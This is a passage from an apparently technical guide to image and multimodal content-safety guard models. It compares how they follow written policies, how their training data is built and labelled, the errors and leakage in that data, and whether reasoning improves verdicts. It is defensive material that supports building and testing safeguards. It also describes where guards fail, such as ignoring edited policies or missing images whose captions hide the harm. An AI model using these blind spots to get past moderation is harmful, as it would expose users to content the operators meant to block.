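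With step-by-step reasoning, SingGuard got 74.2% right, against 64.7% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The improvement came entirely from items that the active policy forbids. When a rule change made acceptable content forbidden, SingGuard was right 57.0% of the time and Qwen 38.0%. When a change made forbidden content acceptable, SingGuard was slightly worse, at 72.2% against 73.8%. Because SingGuard still missed 43% of the newly forbidden items, operators should test a new prohibition at least as thoroughly as a new exemption.

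Shieldstral, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter guard, uses a simpler format. Each request contains an instruction, a rule written as a yes-or-no question, and a document, which may be text, an image or both. According to Mistral, the instruction sets the context and strictness, and can define what counts as unsafe.

A guard trained on ordinary safety data might answer "yes" to any question about a harmful text. To prevent this, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appears in training with two questions, one about each rule, so the guard has to use the question to answer correctly. For example, if the text describes an assault, the answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about kidnapping.

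*Shieldstral* reports that adding these rewritten pairs to the public training data raised the guard's F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 on a set of text examples with categories that differ from those in training. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so the guard also flagged more text that did not match the question. Mistral recovered the precision by blending the weights of this version with those of two others, which raised F1 to 88.7.

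On the final test, the blended guard scored 91.3, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger text guard that reasons before it answers. Both the pairs and this test consist of text, so the 91.3 does not show how well Shieldstral follows a new rule about pictures. Mistral could not rewrite images the way it rewrote text, so it varied the questions about each image and included near misses from related categories.

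### Testing whether the verdict follows the policy

In July 2026, Song and colleagues published an image test that a guard cannot pass by giving each image the same verdict every time. The test has 28 policies, each combining one of seven risk categories, such as violence, privacy or regulated goods, with a setting such as a school, a newsroom or a pharmacy. Each prompt includes an image and seven policies, one from each category, and the correct verdict is "unsafe" if the image violates any of them. The 2,000 prompts use only 265 images, and for 262 of those images the correct verdict is "safe" in some prompts and "unsafe" in others.

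The researchers labeled each combination automatically. Three vision-language models answered factual questions about every image, such as whether it shows a real modern weapon or is a historical record. Logical rules then converted the majority answers into labels. The social network's rule, for example, blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. People who judged the prompts without seeing these labels agreed with them about 89% of the time. A guard's score close to 100% would therefore partly reflect agreement with the models behind the labels.

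The main metric, the Policy Shift Score (PSS), uses pairs of prompts with the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts as correct only if the guard gets both verdicts right. The score is the percentage of correct pairs for each combination of image and category, averaged over all combinations. It is 0 for a guard that ignores the policy and about 25 for one that answers at random.

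| Guard or model | Average F1 | Average PSS | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 3.30 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 66.7 | 64.8 | 0.13 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

The first three guards did much worse than chance on policy shifts, which means they usually gave an image the same verdict when the policy changed. F1 scores don't show this, because half of the prompts should get "unsafe" and a guard that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than GuardReasoner-VL's. The format puts some guards at a disadvantage, since ShieldGemma 2 takes one policy per request and Meta did not design Llama Guard 4 to classify images on their own. Still, an operator who pastes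 a new policy into one of these guards has little reason to expect different verdicts.

PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own guard, and they trained it in two stages. The first stage used 3,000 examples in which they shuffled the order and numbering of the policies, so that the model could not rely on a rule's position. The second used 1,908 pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks it and the other allows it. An extra term in the training objective compares the two:

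pair loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | strict policy) − s(unsafe | permissive policy)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the margin the researchers want between the two scores. Suppose m is 2, and the rifle scores 3.0 under the school policy and 2.5 under the museum policy. The difference is 0.5, so the loss is 1.5, and training pushes the scores apart until they differ by at least 2. Ordinary training only corrects each answer separately.

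The second stage improved the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 only when training included the pair loss. The average was 72.9 after the first stage. Training on the extra prompts reduced it to 59.2 without the pair loss and raised it to 76.9 with the loss. The model's PSS rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on the 12 policies it had not seen in training, but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on the 16 familiar ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's PSS on unfamiliar policies fell slightly, from 52.2 to 50.5.

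The averages in the table also favour PolicyShiftGuard because half of the test uses policies it was trained on. On unfamiliar policies alone, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a higher F1 (74.2 against 67.0), but PolicyShiftGuard correctly changed its verdict more often and was about 36 times as fast. All the policies were in English and had the same orderly structure, so the results may not apply to a policy that is in another language or is written like a contract.

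### Fixed categories against written policies

A guard with fixed categories is consistent because operators don't write its policy, so two companies that use the same version get the same verdict on the same image. With a written policy, the verdict can depend on the wording, and SingGuard's developers warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can make it inconsistent. But some guards that accept a written policy behave as though their categories were fixed. When Helff and colleagues tested ImageGuard, its balanced accuracy was 69.7% with its own default policy and 71.0% with LlavaGuard's very different one. An operator can easily mistake such stable results for evidence that the guard is applying the written policy.

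Written policies are easier to audit than fixed categories. A fixed guard may flag an image under its weapons category, but thousands of training labels define that category, and the operator usually cannot inspect them. A policy-conditioned guard can name the rule, and the operator can store the exact wording in force that day. The named rule may still not be what caused the verdict. If the rule is removed, the image is run again and the verdict stays the same, the guard was not applying the text, provided no other rule covers the image. Song and colleagues' labelling method suggests a stricter arrangement, in which a model outputs only facts about the image and ordinary software applies the rule. They used it to create labels and did not test it as a working guard.

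Most of the work of changing fixed categories is likely to be labelling, since each of LlavaGuard's training runs took less than four hours on five GPUs. Changing a written policy takes minutes, but the guard has to process the policy text with every request.

A guard can also miss violations when its policy contains many rules. SingGuard found that checking one rule at a time was more reliable than giving the model all of them together, because unrelated rules distracted it. However, checking 20 rules separately takes 20 passes through the guard. SingGuard therefore includes a version that processes the image once and checks all the rules in parallel, with each check unable to use the text of the other rules. With Shieldstral, an operator still has to run all 20 checks separately.

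A fixed check is better for a prohibition that is the same in every product, such as the one on CSAM, because no policy edit can accidentally switch the check off. A written ban is easy to switch off by accident. Song and colleagues' medical policy, for example, lifts its ban on images that sexualise minors when the context is medical or educational. The purpose was presumably to allow paediatric illustrations, but the wording permits more than that. Rules that vary with the audience, country or product are better written as text, provided the operator has seen the guard change its verdicts when the text changes.

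### Revising one rule from draft to use

Consider an app where secondary-school pupils share photographs from history trips. The operator's first draft of a weapons rule is short:

> Block content involving weapons.

This would block the museum rifle, which is the kind of picture the app exists for. The second draft adds an exemption:

> Block content involving weapons, except for educational purposes.

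A guard cannot see a purpose. A pupil could say that any picture was for a history project, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about it. The third draft follows LlavaGuard's two lists and describes only what is visible in the image:

> **Should not show:** a real or replica weapon aimed at a person; a real firearm outside the settings listed below.
>
> **Can show:** a weapon in a display case or on a museum mount; a re-enactor carrying a weapon without aiming it; a weapon in a historical photograph or painting; knives and tools in ordinary use.
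>
> If an image fits both lists, block it.

Before running a guard, the operator can read each draft against a few test images and write down the verdict that the words require:

| Test image | Intended verdict | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle in a museum case | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Pupil aiming a replica pistol at a classmate | Block | Block | Unclear | Block |
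| Handgun lying on a bed | Block | Block | Unclear | Block |
| Bread knife on a lunch table | Allow | Unclear | Unclear | Allow |
| 1940s photograph of a soldier aiming at a prisoner | Allow | Block | Allow | Block |

The third draft settles the unclear cases but fails on the last image, which fits both lists. Letting the "can" list win would fix that, but it would also allow a picture of a re-enactor's musket in which a pupil beside him aims a pistol at a friend. A narrower change is to limit the first prohibition to the present day:

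> A present-day photograph **should not show** a real or replica weapon aimed at a person, or a real firearm outside the settings listed below.

The wartime photograph now fits only the "can" list, and the other four verdicts stay the same. The operator still has to decide how to treat a pupil's picture of that photograph on a museum wall, and should add such a picture to the test images.

The operator then has to adapt the text to the guard. LlavaGuard can take the two lists as they are, in place of its own rule on weapons. SingGuard needs a title for the rule, and the operator has to include every other rule that should stay in force. With Shieldstral, it is easier to ask two questions, one about weapons aimed at people and one about firearms outside the permitted settings, put the definitions in the instruction, and block the image if either answer is "yes".

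Finally, the operator runs the guard on the test images with both the third draft and the revised text. Only the verdict on the wartime photograph should change. If it stays at "block", the guard has not applied the edit. If the guard now blocks the bread knife, the new wording has had an unintended effect. Five images are enough to find mistakes in the wording, but estimating the guard's error rate takes a much larger labelled set.

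## Building and labelling the training data

A guard learns to apply a policy from labelled examples, and harmful images are harder to obtain than harmful text. Builders of text guards can have a language model write the examples, as Mistral did for Shieldstral. Harmful images have to be photographed, collected from the web or generated, and commercial image generators block many of the prompts that would produce them. Some images, above all CSAM, are illegal to view or own, so most builders have to leave them to organisations with controlled access.

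Labelling also harms the people who do it. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled 12,932 images themselves so that nobody else had to look at them. They collected the images by searching a public web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for 158 phrases describing unsafe content. They judged only 4,048 (31%) to be unsafe and found another 2,786 too unclear to label. Although the labellers all worked from the same definitions, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

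Human labelling tends to produce small datasets. For LlavaGuard, Helff and colleagues started from an existing image collection with many images of violence and hate but almost none of sexual content. They searched the web until every category had at least 100 images, and people graded each image on a four-step scale from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". The final dataset had 5,466 samples, including those with altered policies. A model wrote the rationales, but the researchers gave it the human verdict first because rationales written without the verdict often ignored the policy.

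### How Google built ShieldGemma 2's training set

Google replaced most of this human work with models. *ShieldGemma 2* describes the process, which has six steps:

1. Google defines the policy, with its exceptions and a few worked examples. The violence policy, for instance, forbids "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence".
2. A generator expands the policy into trees. In the topic tree, terrorism branches into narrower subjects such as arms and ammunition. Other trees cover the people shown, the setting, the region and the style of picture.
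3. The generator takes an end point, or leaf, from each tree and combines them into an image prompt. Arms, social media, Africa and pointillism become a request for a pointillist painting of a gunman in a Marrakech market.
4. Google's Imagen models turn the prompts into about 10,000 images per policy. Google assesses the results, adjusts the trees, examples and settings, and repeats the process.
5. Google adds images from WebLI, its collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. A text classifier scores the captions of a random sample, and Google keeps images whose caption has a probability above 0.1 of breaking at least one policy. It then picks 120,000 of these at random.
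6. A larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, labels the images. Its instructions contain the policy and a few solved examples, and make it break each judgment into smaller questions.

The trees add variety by letting the generator combine 20 topics, 10 settings, 8 regions and 12 styles into 19,200 different prompts, whereas a model asked simply for violent scenes would probably repeat a few familiar ones. The low caption threshold also helps by letting in many harmless pictures with suspicious captions, which the guard needs as counterexamples.

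Half of the training examples require only a "Yes" or "No", and the other half also require a short rationale. Google can prepare data for a new policy quickly because it needs only a few human-made examples. But whenever Gemini misinterprets the policy, its mistake enters the training data labelled as a correct answer.

### Borderline images

To find difficult cases, Google generated prompts that ShieldGemma 1, its earlier text guard, misclassified. It counted a verdict as a mistake if it differed from that of a much larger Gemini-based judge. Google then made images from these prompts, which included both false alarms and misses. For example, a prompt for a photograph of open-heart surgery might qualify if ShieldGemma 1 flagged it as gore and the judge passed it. Both verdicts apply only to the prompt's text, and the image may be milder or worse than the prompt suggests, so it needs its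 own label.

Google also trained a version without this borderline data. The table gives both versions' results on Google's own test, in percent:

| Policy | Precision, with / without | Recall, with / without | F1, with / without | F1 lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 87.6 / 85.9 | 89.7 / 91.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 | 0 |
| Dangerous content | 95.6 / 91.8 | 91.9 / 90.9 | 93.7 / 91.3 | 2.4 |
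| Violence | 80.3 / 76.1 | 90.4 / 89.6 | 85.0 / 82.3 | 2.7 |

Google reports a loss of 2.6 points on dangerous content in the paper's text, but 2.4 in its table. The benefit came mainly from fewer false alarms. The violence test had about 500 images, roughly 340 of them harmless, so the higher precision amounts to about ten fewer false alarms. For sexual content, recall fell by as much as precision rose.

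These differences are small, and the test images came from the same pipeline as the training images. The comparison also doesn't show whether adding the same number of ordinary images would have helped as much. A builder who already has a small guard and a larger judge can still try the method with little extra work, and should include an equal-sized batch of ordinary images as a control.

### SafeAtlas-VL: separate labels for image, request and answer

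ShieldGemma 2's data trains a guard to judge images on their own. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset that also covers conversations about images. It has 1,503,284 training instances based on 746,895 images: 228,727 judgments of an image alone, 528,916 of a request with its image, and 745,641 of an answer with the request and image as context.

The researchers started with 238 million candidate images, 89% from the web and the rest from image generators. They kept those that closely matched one of more than 8,480 short descriptions of harmful scenes. Vision-language models then wrote four requests for each image and four answers to each request. Two of the requests came from instructions designed to draw out harmful text. One answer came from a model told to be strict, one from a model with no special instructions, and two from models pushed to comply.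 The same request can therefore appear with both a refusal and a harmful answer, which stops the guard from judging an answer by the request alone.

Three existing guards labelled the requests and answers. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each returned "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, a text guard from Alibaba that did not receive the images, could also return "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers added that label because safety datasets differ in strictness. An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode.

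The three guards' verdicts can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways. Wang and colleagues did not take a majority vote. They ran the guards on two datasets that already had safety labels, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and measured how often each combination went with an unsafe item. They then grouped the combinations into five levels:

| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe core: all three guards agree | 2.7% | 6.6% |
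| 2. Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| 3. Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| 4. Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| 5. Unsafe core: all three guards agree | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The levels reflect how far the guards agree rather than how serious the harm is. A mild insult that all three guards flag goes to level 5, while a disguised request for a weapon may get level 2. Agreement and severity are still related. When reviewers compared items at least two levels apart, they judged the higher one riskier 80% of the time, compared with only 62% for neighbouring levels. An operator should not use these levels to decide which cases need the most urgent response.

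Wang and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, label each image without text, and discarded the image if the labels conflicted. This probably removed many of the ambiguous pictures that ShieldGemma 2's borderline method is meant to add. On the dataset's own test, the resulting 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 73.5 on images, 95.4 on requests and 93.2 on answers. The smaller number of image examples may also have contributed to the lower image score.

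The dataset is not fully public. Builders can request one million of the annotations through Hugging Face's *SafeAtlas-VL* page, and the rest are promised for later. They may not need them all, since accuracy improved only slightly when the researchers used the full dataset instead of half.

### What an ordinal head adds to a yes/no label

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model to write the labels as text. They then froze it and trained an ordinal head, a small extra layer for categories that have an order. The head reduces each item to a single number r and compares it with four learned thresholds, β₁ to β₄, which always stay in increasing order:

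P(level is above k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − βₖ)))

This gives the probability that the item is above level 1, above level 2, and so on. The risk score is the average of the four probabilities, multiplied by 100. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and users ask three questions about a photograph of a padlock, for which r is −4, 0 and 4:

| Request | Above level 1 | Above level 2 | Above level 3 | Above level 4 | Score |
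|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brand is this? | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 8 |
| How can I open it without the key? | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 50 |
| How can I open my neighbour's without being noticed? | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 92 |

With yes/no labels, the labeller has to group the second request with either the first or the third, and the guard learns the same grouping. An ordinal label places it between them, so the operator can pass the first request, block the third and send the second to a reviewer. A yes/no guard also produces a score, but its training labels never mark a case as uncertain.

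The order of the levels also affects how training corrects mistakes. If an item belongs at level 5, a guard that puts it at level 4 gets one of the four comparisons wrong, and one that puts it at level 1 gets all four wrong. Wang and colleagues also soften the targets, so a level 3 item counts as 53% level 3, 22% each for levels 2 and 4, and under 2% each for levels 1 and 5. This softening gives a clearly safe item a target score of about 8 instead of 0. The example on Hugging Face's *SafeAtlas Guard 4B* page, a harmless answer about a red apple, scores 11.83.

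The ordinal head added little accuracy. Over 11 outside tests, models trained on yes/no labels had an average F1 of about 68, and models trained to write one of the five labels had about 78. Computing a score from the probabilities of the five written labels raised this to between 79.6 and 80.9, and using the ordinal head with softened targets raised it to between 80.4 and 81.2. Most of the gain appears to come from the five labels. However, the yes/no models trained only on items at levels 1 and 5 and never saw a disputed case, so the ten-point difference may be due to the harder examples and not the five-level grading. Training a yes/no model on the disputed items too, with majority labels, would separate the two effects.

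### Errors inherited from the labeller

A guard trained on another model's labels tends to copy that model's mistakes, though random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. When five people graded 600 SafeAtlas-VL items, their most common verdict matched the original label in 52.5% of cases and the trained guard's prediction in 59.8%, so the guard was somewhat more accurate than its training labels.

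Consistent labelling mistakes don't cancel out. If a labeller never recognises a hateful symbol, every example with that symbol trains the guard to allow it. Adding a second labeller helps only if it makes different mistakes. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V and Q16, a much smaller classifier, had classified as safe, some of which showed tattoos of neo-Nazi symbols.

The choice of labeller can change the data considerably. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues used LlavaGuard to label 7.94 million generated images, and it flagged 1.2%. Removing every image flagged by at least one of four safety classifiers cut the pool by 14.7%. Part of the difference comes from the classifiers' different policies. Models also disagree about text, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that every pair of models tested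 gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of items.

A test set labelled by the same model as the training data hides that model's labelling errors. The same three guards labelled SafeAtlas's training data and its test set. The 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas guard had an F1 of 95.4 on requests in that test set, but scored between 81.7 and 94.1 on three outside sets of requests with images. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small text guard, avoided the problem by using an independently labelled test set to choose the labelling model. The winning candidate, Llama Guard 3 8B, had an average F1 of only 0.517 across categories. A smaller version produced hardly any self-harm labels, which would have left the new guard with almost no examples of that harm.

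Relabelling by a stronger model is quick but hard to verify. In *Protect* (2025), a paper on a guard for several media, a larger model changed about 21% of the original labels. Most changes were from violation to pass, but the number of changes does not show how many were right. Human review is probably most useful for disputed cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong text guard had got wrong, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and unsafe. Training on the new labels raised another guard's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

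### Captions that miss what the picture shows

Google's caption filter can select an image only if its caption sounds harmful. Helff and colleagues found an ImageNet picture labelled "bath tub" that mainly showed explicit nudity. A filter that used only that label would have skipped it. Because Gemini labels the images rather than the captions, misleading captions should not cause many wrong labels in ShieldGemma 2's data, but they can keep harmful images out of it. The guard may then miss the kinds of harmful images that people post with captions that don't indicate the harm, or with no caption at all.

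A builder can estimate how many harmful images the filter misses by labelling a random sample of the images it rejected. If 10 of 2,000 sampled images are harmful, the rate is 0.5%, and a rejected pool of 10 million would contain about 50,000 harmful images that never reached training. The harmful images in the sample also show which subjects the filter misses.

Wang and colleagues avoided captions by comparing the pictures directly with written descriptions of harmful scenes. They used CLIP, a model that measures how similar an image is to a piece of text. This method finds only what the descriptions cover, and some of them are odd. The published keywords for lending, for example, are all about PayPal. None of the 15 harm categories is for sexual content, and a description of explicit nudity appears under sexism, within the category "unfair". An operator who sends flagged images to different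 teams by category would have to allow for this. The researchers also excluded images flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces, so a guard with rules about either needs other data.

### Generated images against real photographs

Generated images are the easiest way to fill gaps in training data, but a guard trained on them may do worse on photographs. Qu and colleagues tested MultiHeaded, a detector trained only on AI-generated images. Its F1 for violence was 0.533 on generated images and 0.247 on real ones. NSFW_Detector, which was trained on web images, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.783 on real sexual images and 0.678 on generated ones. When they turned real unsafe photographs into oil paintings or arranged them in grids, detectors trained on real images generally made more mistakes as the changes grew stronger.

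These were small detectors from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model with much broader training, averaged 0.712 on real images and 0.707 on generated ones, but on hateful images it scored 0.556 on real ones and 0.254 on generated ones. A builder should therefore report results separately for real and generated images within each category.

ShieldGemma 2 has some protection because Google trained it on both web images (about 120,000) and generated ones (about 30,000), before adding the borderline data. But its internal test set was entirely generated, so the scores on it are weak evidence of how the model handles photographs. Its F1 for sexual content was 88.6 on that test and 64.2 on images from UnsafeBench, which has both kinds. Google had relabelled the UnsafeBench images under its own policy, which left fewer harmful ones, and that alone tends to lower precision and therefore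 F1.

If most of the harmful training images are generated and most of the harmless ones are photographs, the guard may also learn to treat a generated look as a sign of harm. Keeping the share of generated images about equal in both groups reduces this risk. *SafetyPairs* (2025) edits an image to produce safe and unsafe versions that differ only in the harmful detail, so the guard can't use style to tell them apart. *Data Safety* (2026) proposes deciding how many photographs to add by measuring how far the generated images differ from real ones and estimating the share of real data needed for a target accuracy. That work used general images, so guard builders would have to test the estimate on safety data.

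### Leakage between training and test sets

If test images also appear in the training data, a guard can score well by memorising them. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found images shared between training and test data in all seven of the widely used image collections it examined. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%. These were general collections, but safety datasets often draw on the same public sources. UnsafeBench, for example, took its real images from the web collection LAION-5B, parts of which may also be in the training data of the vision-language model that a guard is built on.

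Leakage typically shows up as a very high score on a public test and a much lower one on new material. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a text classifier had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on an unseen test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance among larger text guards on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests leakage as a possible cause.

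A builder can search for images that appear in both the training and test sets using the method of Ramos and colleagues, who used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers and compared every test image with its closest matches in the training data. They treated pairs with a similarity of 0.98 or more as identical and pairs from 0.95 to 0.98 as near-identical. These strict limits almost never produce a false match, but the lower one caught only 16% of images that had been rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. Finding no matches is therefore weak evidence that the sets are separate, so a test set of newly collected images is safer.

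When one image has several requests and answers, as in SafeAtlas-VL, all of them should go into the same set, either training or test. The public release of SafeAtlas-VL numbers images separately in each set, so anyone checking for images that appear in both has to compare the pictures rather than their numbers.

Test data can also influence a guard without entering its training set. Wang and colleagues defined their five levels using validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and four of their seven outside tests with images come from those two datasets. On the other three, the 8-billion-parameter guard's average F1 is 78.1, compared with 73.3 for the best competing guard. This lead is about as large as the lead on all seven tests, so the overlap does not seem to explain it.

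## Letting the guard reason before its verdict

Most guards give their verdict in the first word or two of output. A reasoning guard first writes a few sentences about the content and the policy, and gives the verdict at the end. A language model computes each new word from its input and from everything it has already written, so the reasoning becomes part of what the verdict can depend on:

Direct guard: P(verdict | policy, request)

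Reasoning guard: P(verdict | policy, request, reasoning)

Writing out its reasoning gives the guard model more computation before it gives a verdict and lets it handle one question at a time, but the extra text takes longer to generate.

### One request, judged both ways

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a small safe in a hotel wardrobe and asks, "How do I open this without the code?" The policy forbids help with theft. A direct guard might return "unsafe" with a probability of 0.62. A reasoning guard might write this instead:

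> The photograph shows a hotel-room safe next to an open suitcase. The user wants to open the safe without its code. A guest who has forgotten the code would ask this, and so might a thief. Nothing in the picture or the wording suggests that the safe belongs to someone else. The policy forbids help with theft, and the user has not asked for that. Verdict: safe.

Both outputs are invented, and an operator could reasonably prefer either verdict. The second is about 80 tokens long, which adds 0.8 seconds at 100 tokens per second, but it gives a reviewer claims to check, such as whether the picture contains a suitcase.

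The reasoning also changes the score. Once the model has written that the request does not ask for help with theft, it will probably assign nearly all the probability to "safe", even though the case is no clearer. An operator who relies on a threshold loses the information that the 0.62 score provided.

### How GuardReasoner-VL learns to reason

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained an early reasoning guard for images and text. They started from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. Their training set has 123,096 examples with 631,795 reasoning steps, about five per example. Of these examples, 52% are text only, 37% combine text with an image, and 11% are images only.

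OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps. The researchers gave it the correct verdicts and told it to keep its reasoning consistent with them, without mentioning that it had them. This ensures that the reasoning leads to the correct verdict, but GPT-4o was justifying a verdict it had been given.

The model first learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce GPT-4o's reasoning followed by the verdicts on the request and the answer. In the second stage, online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, a formula scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

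The second stage uses about 12,000 difficult examples. To find them, the researchers ran the first-stage model four times on every training example and kept those it got wrong all four times. They made a fifth of the final set by joining pairs of examples, merging both their texts and their images. A joined example counts as harmful if either part is harmful, which teaches the guard to find a harmful item among harmless material. This selection method may also keep mislabeled examples, because a correct answer from the model would be counted as wrong.

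For each example, the model writes 16 outputs, and training compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Each update has a size limit that shrinks during training, so the model can change more at the start than at the end.

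The reward itself has two parts:

safety reward = format × (0.5 × request verdict correct + 0.5 × answer verdict correct)

final reward = (safety reward − 1) / min(length, β)²

Each term in the first line is 1 or 0. The format term is 0 if the reasoning or the verdicts are not in their required places, which encourages output that software can read. The two correctness terms give equal weight to judging requests and judging answers. In the second line, length is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β (beta) is a cap. With β = 1, the final rewards are as follows:

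| Outcome | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One verdict wrong | −50 | −12.5 | −2 |
| Both wrong, or bad format | −100 | −25 | −4 |

A fully correct output gets the maximum reward of 0 whatever its length, so the formula does nothing to shorten reasoning that already works. A mistake is penalized less if the reasoning before it was longer, which encourages the model to write more on examples it gets wrong.

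A second version, called Eco, sets β to one sixth, so reasoning beyond that length no longer softens the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter Eco guard generated 180 tokens per item and had an average F1 of 77.2, compared with 208 tokens and 78.3 for the standard version.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Liu and colleagues report a lead of 19.27 points in average F1 over the next best model, which was the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

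| What the model judged | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| Images alone | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| Requests with an image | 66.0 | 85.6 |
| Text answers | 62.3 | 79.4 |
| Answers about an image | 60.0 | 73.2 |
| Average over both tasks | 59.1 | 78.3 |

The unmodified model had no training as a guard, so the 19-point difference includes the effect of the labelled examples as well as the reasoning. The image tests also come from the same collections as the training data. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, against the same model trained on the same examples without the reasoning. The version with reasoning did better, but they show the result only in a chart without printed values.

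Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, give numbers for such a comparison. Their guard, OmniGuard, takes text, images, video and sound. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model for the same media, and trained it on more than 210,000 examples. Larger models wrote a critique for each example, which explains the correct label. The researchers then trained one 7-billion-parameter version on the labels alone and another on the labels and critiques:

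| Medium | F1, labels only | F1, labels and critiques | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.7 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Images | 74.0 | 75.2 | 1.2 |
| Video | 79.8 | 81.4 | 1.6 |
| Sound | 63.7 | 65.8 | 2.1 |

The gains are consistent but far below 19 points. Critiques seemed to help more on tests that combine media. Training on labels alone made the guard less accurate than the unmodified model at judging text with video and text with sound, while training with critiques improved its accuracy. But the researchers report only accuracy for these tests, as they do for test sets in which every item is unsafe, where a guard can improve its score just by flagging more items.

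Like LlavaGuard, OmniGuard writes its explanation after the verdict, so the gain must come from training on critiques. An operator who doesn't need the explanation could stop the output after the verdict and avoid most of the delay that the researchers list as a limitation.

NVIDIA's guard from June 2026 allows a more direct test, because an operator can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that takes text in 12 languages and one image. In its standard mode it returns verdicts and category names. When an operator supplies a custom policy, it can write a short reasoning trace first. NVIDIA compared the two settings on nine custom policies from two collections:

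| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 | +0.03 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 | +0.11 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 | −0.13 |

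The average score is 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score for five policies and lowered it for three, and the largest gain and largest loss were nearly the same size. An operator's decision about whether reasoning is worth the wait could depend on which policy they look at, since it raised the score for game development and lowered it for film production. NVIDIA does not report this comparison for its image tests.

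The evidence from text guards is less favourable. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) retrained the same underlying model with and without the recipe of GuardReasoner, the text-only forerunner of GuardReasoner-VL. Training the model to give only the verdict worked just as well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that existing reasoning guards do not consistently outperform other guards. On present evidence, a builder can expect reasoning data to add one or two points, and possibly none.

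The reasoning data doesn't have to be expensive to collect. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a text guard trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, but improved little beyond 5,000. A builder can try the method on a few thousand examples before paying for 123,000.

### Video, sound and shorter reasoning

Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni on 181,000 examples, in the same two stages as GuardReasoner-VL. They changed how they selected difficult examples for reinforcement learning, keeping those that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Under the advantage formula, the model learns nothing from an example if all its outputs score the same. Leaving out the examples it always gets wrong probably also removes some bad labels.

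They also reversed the treatment of length:

reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

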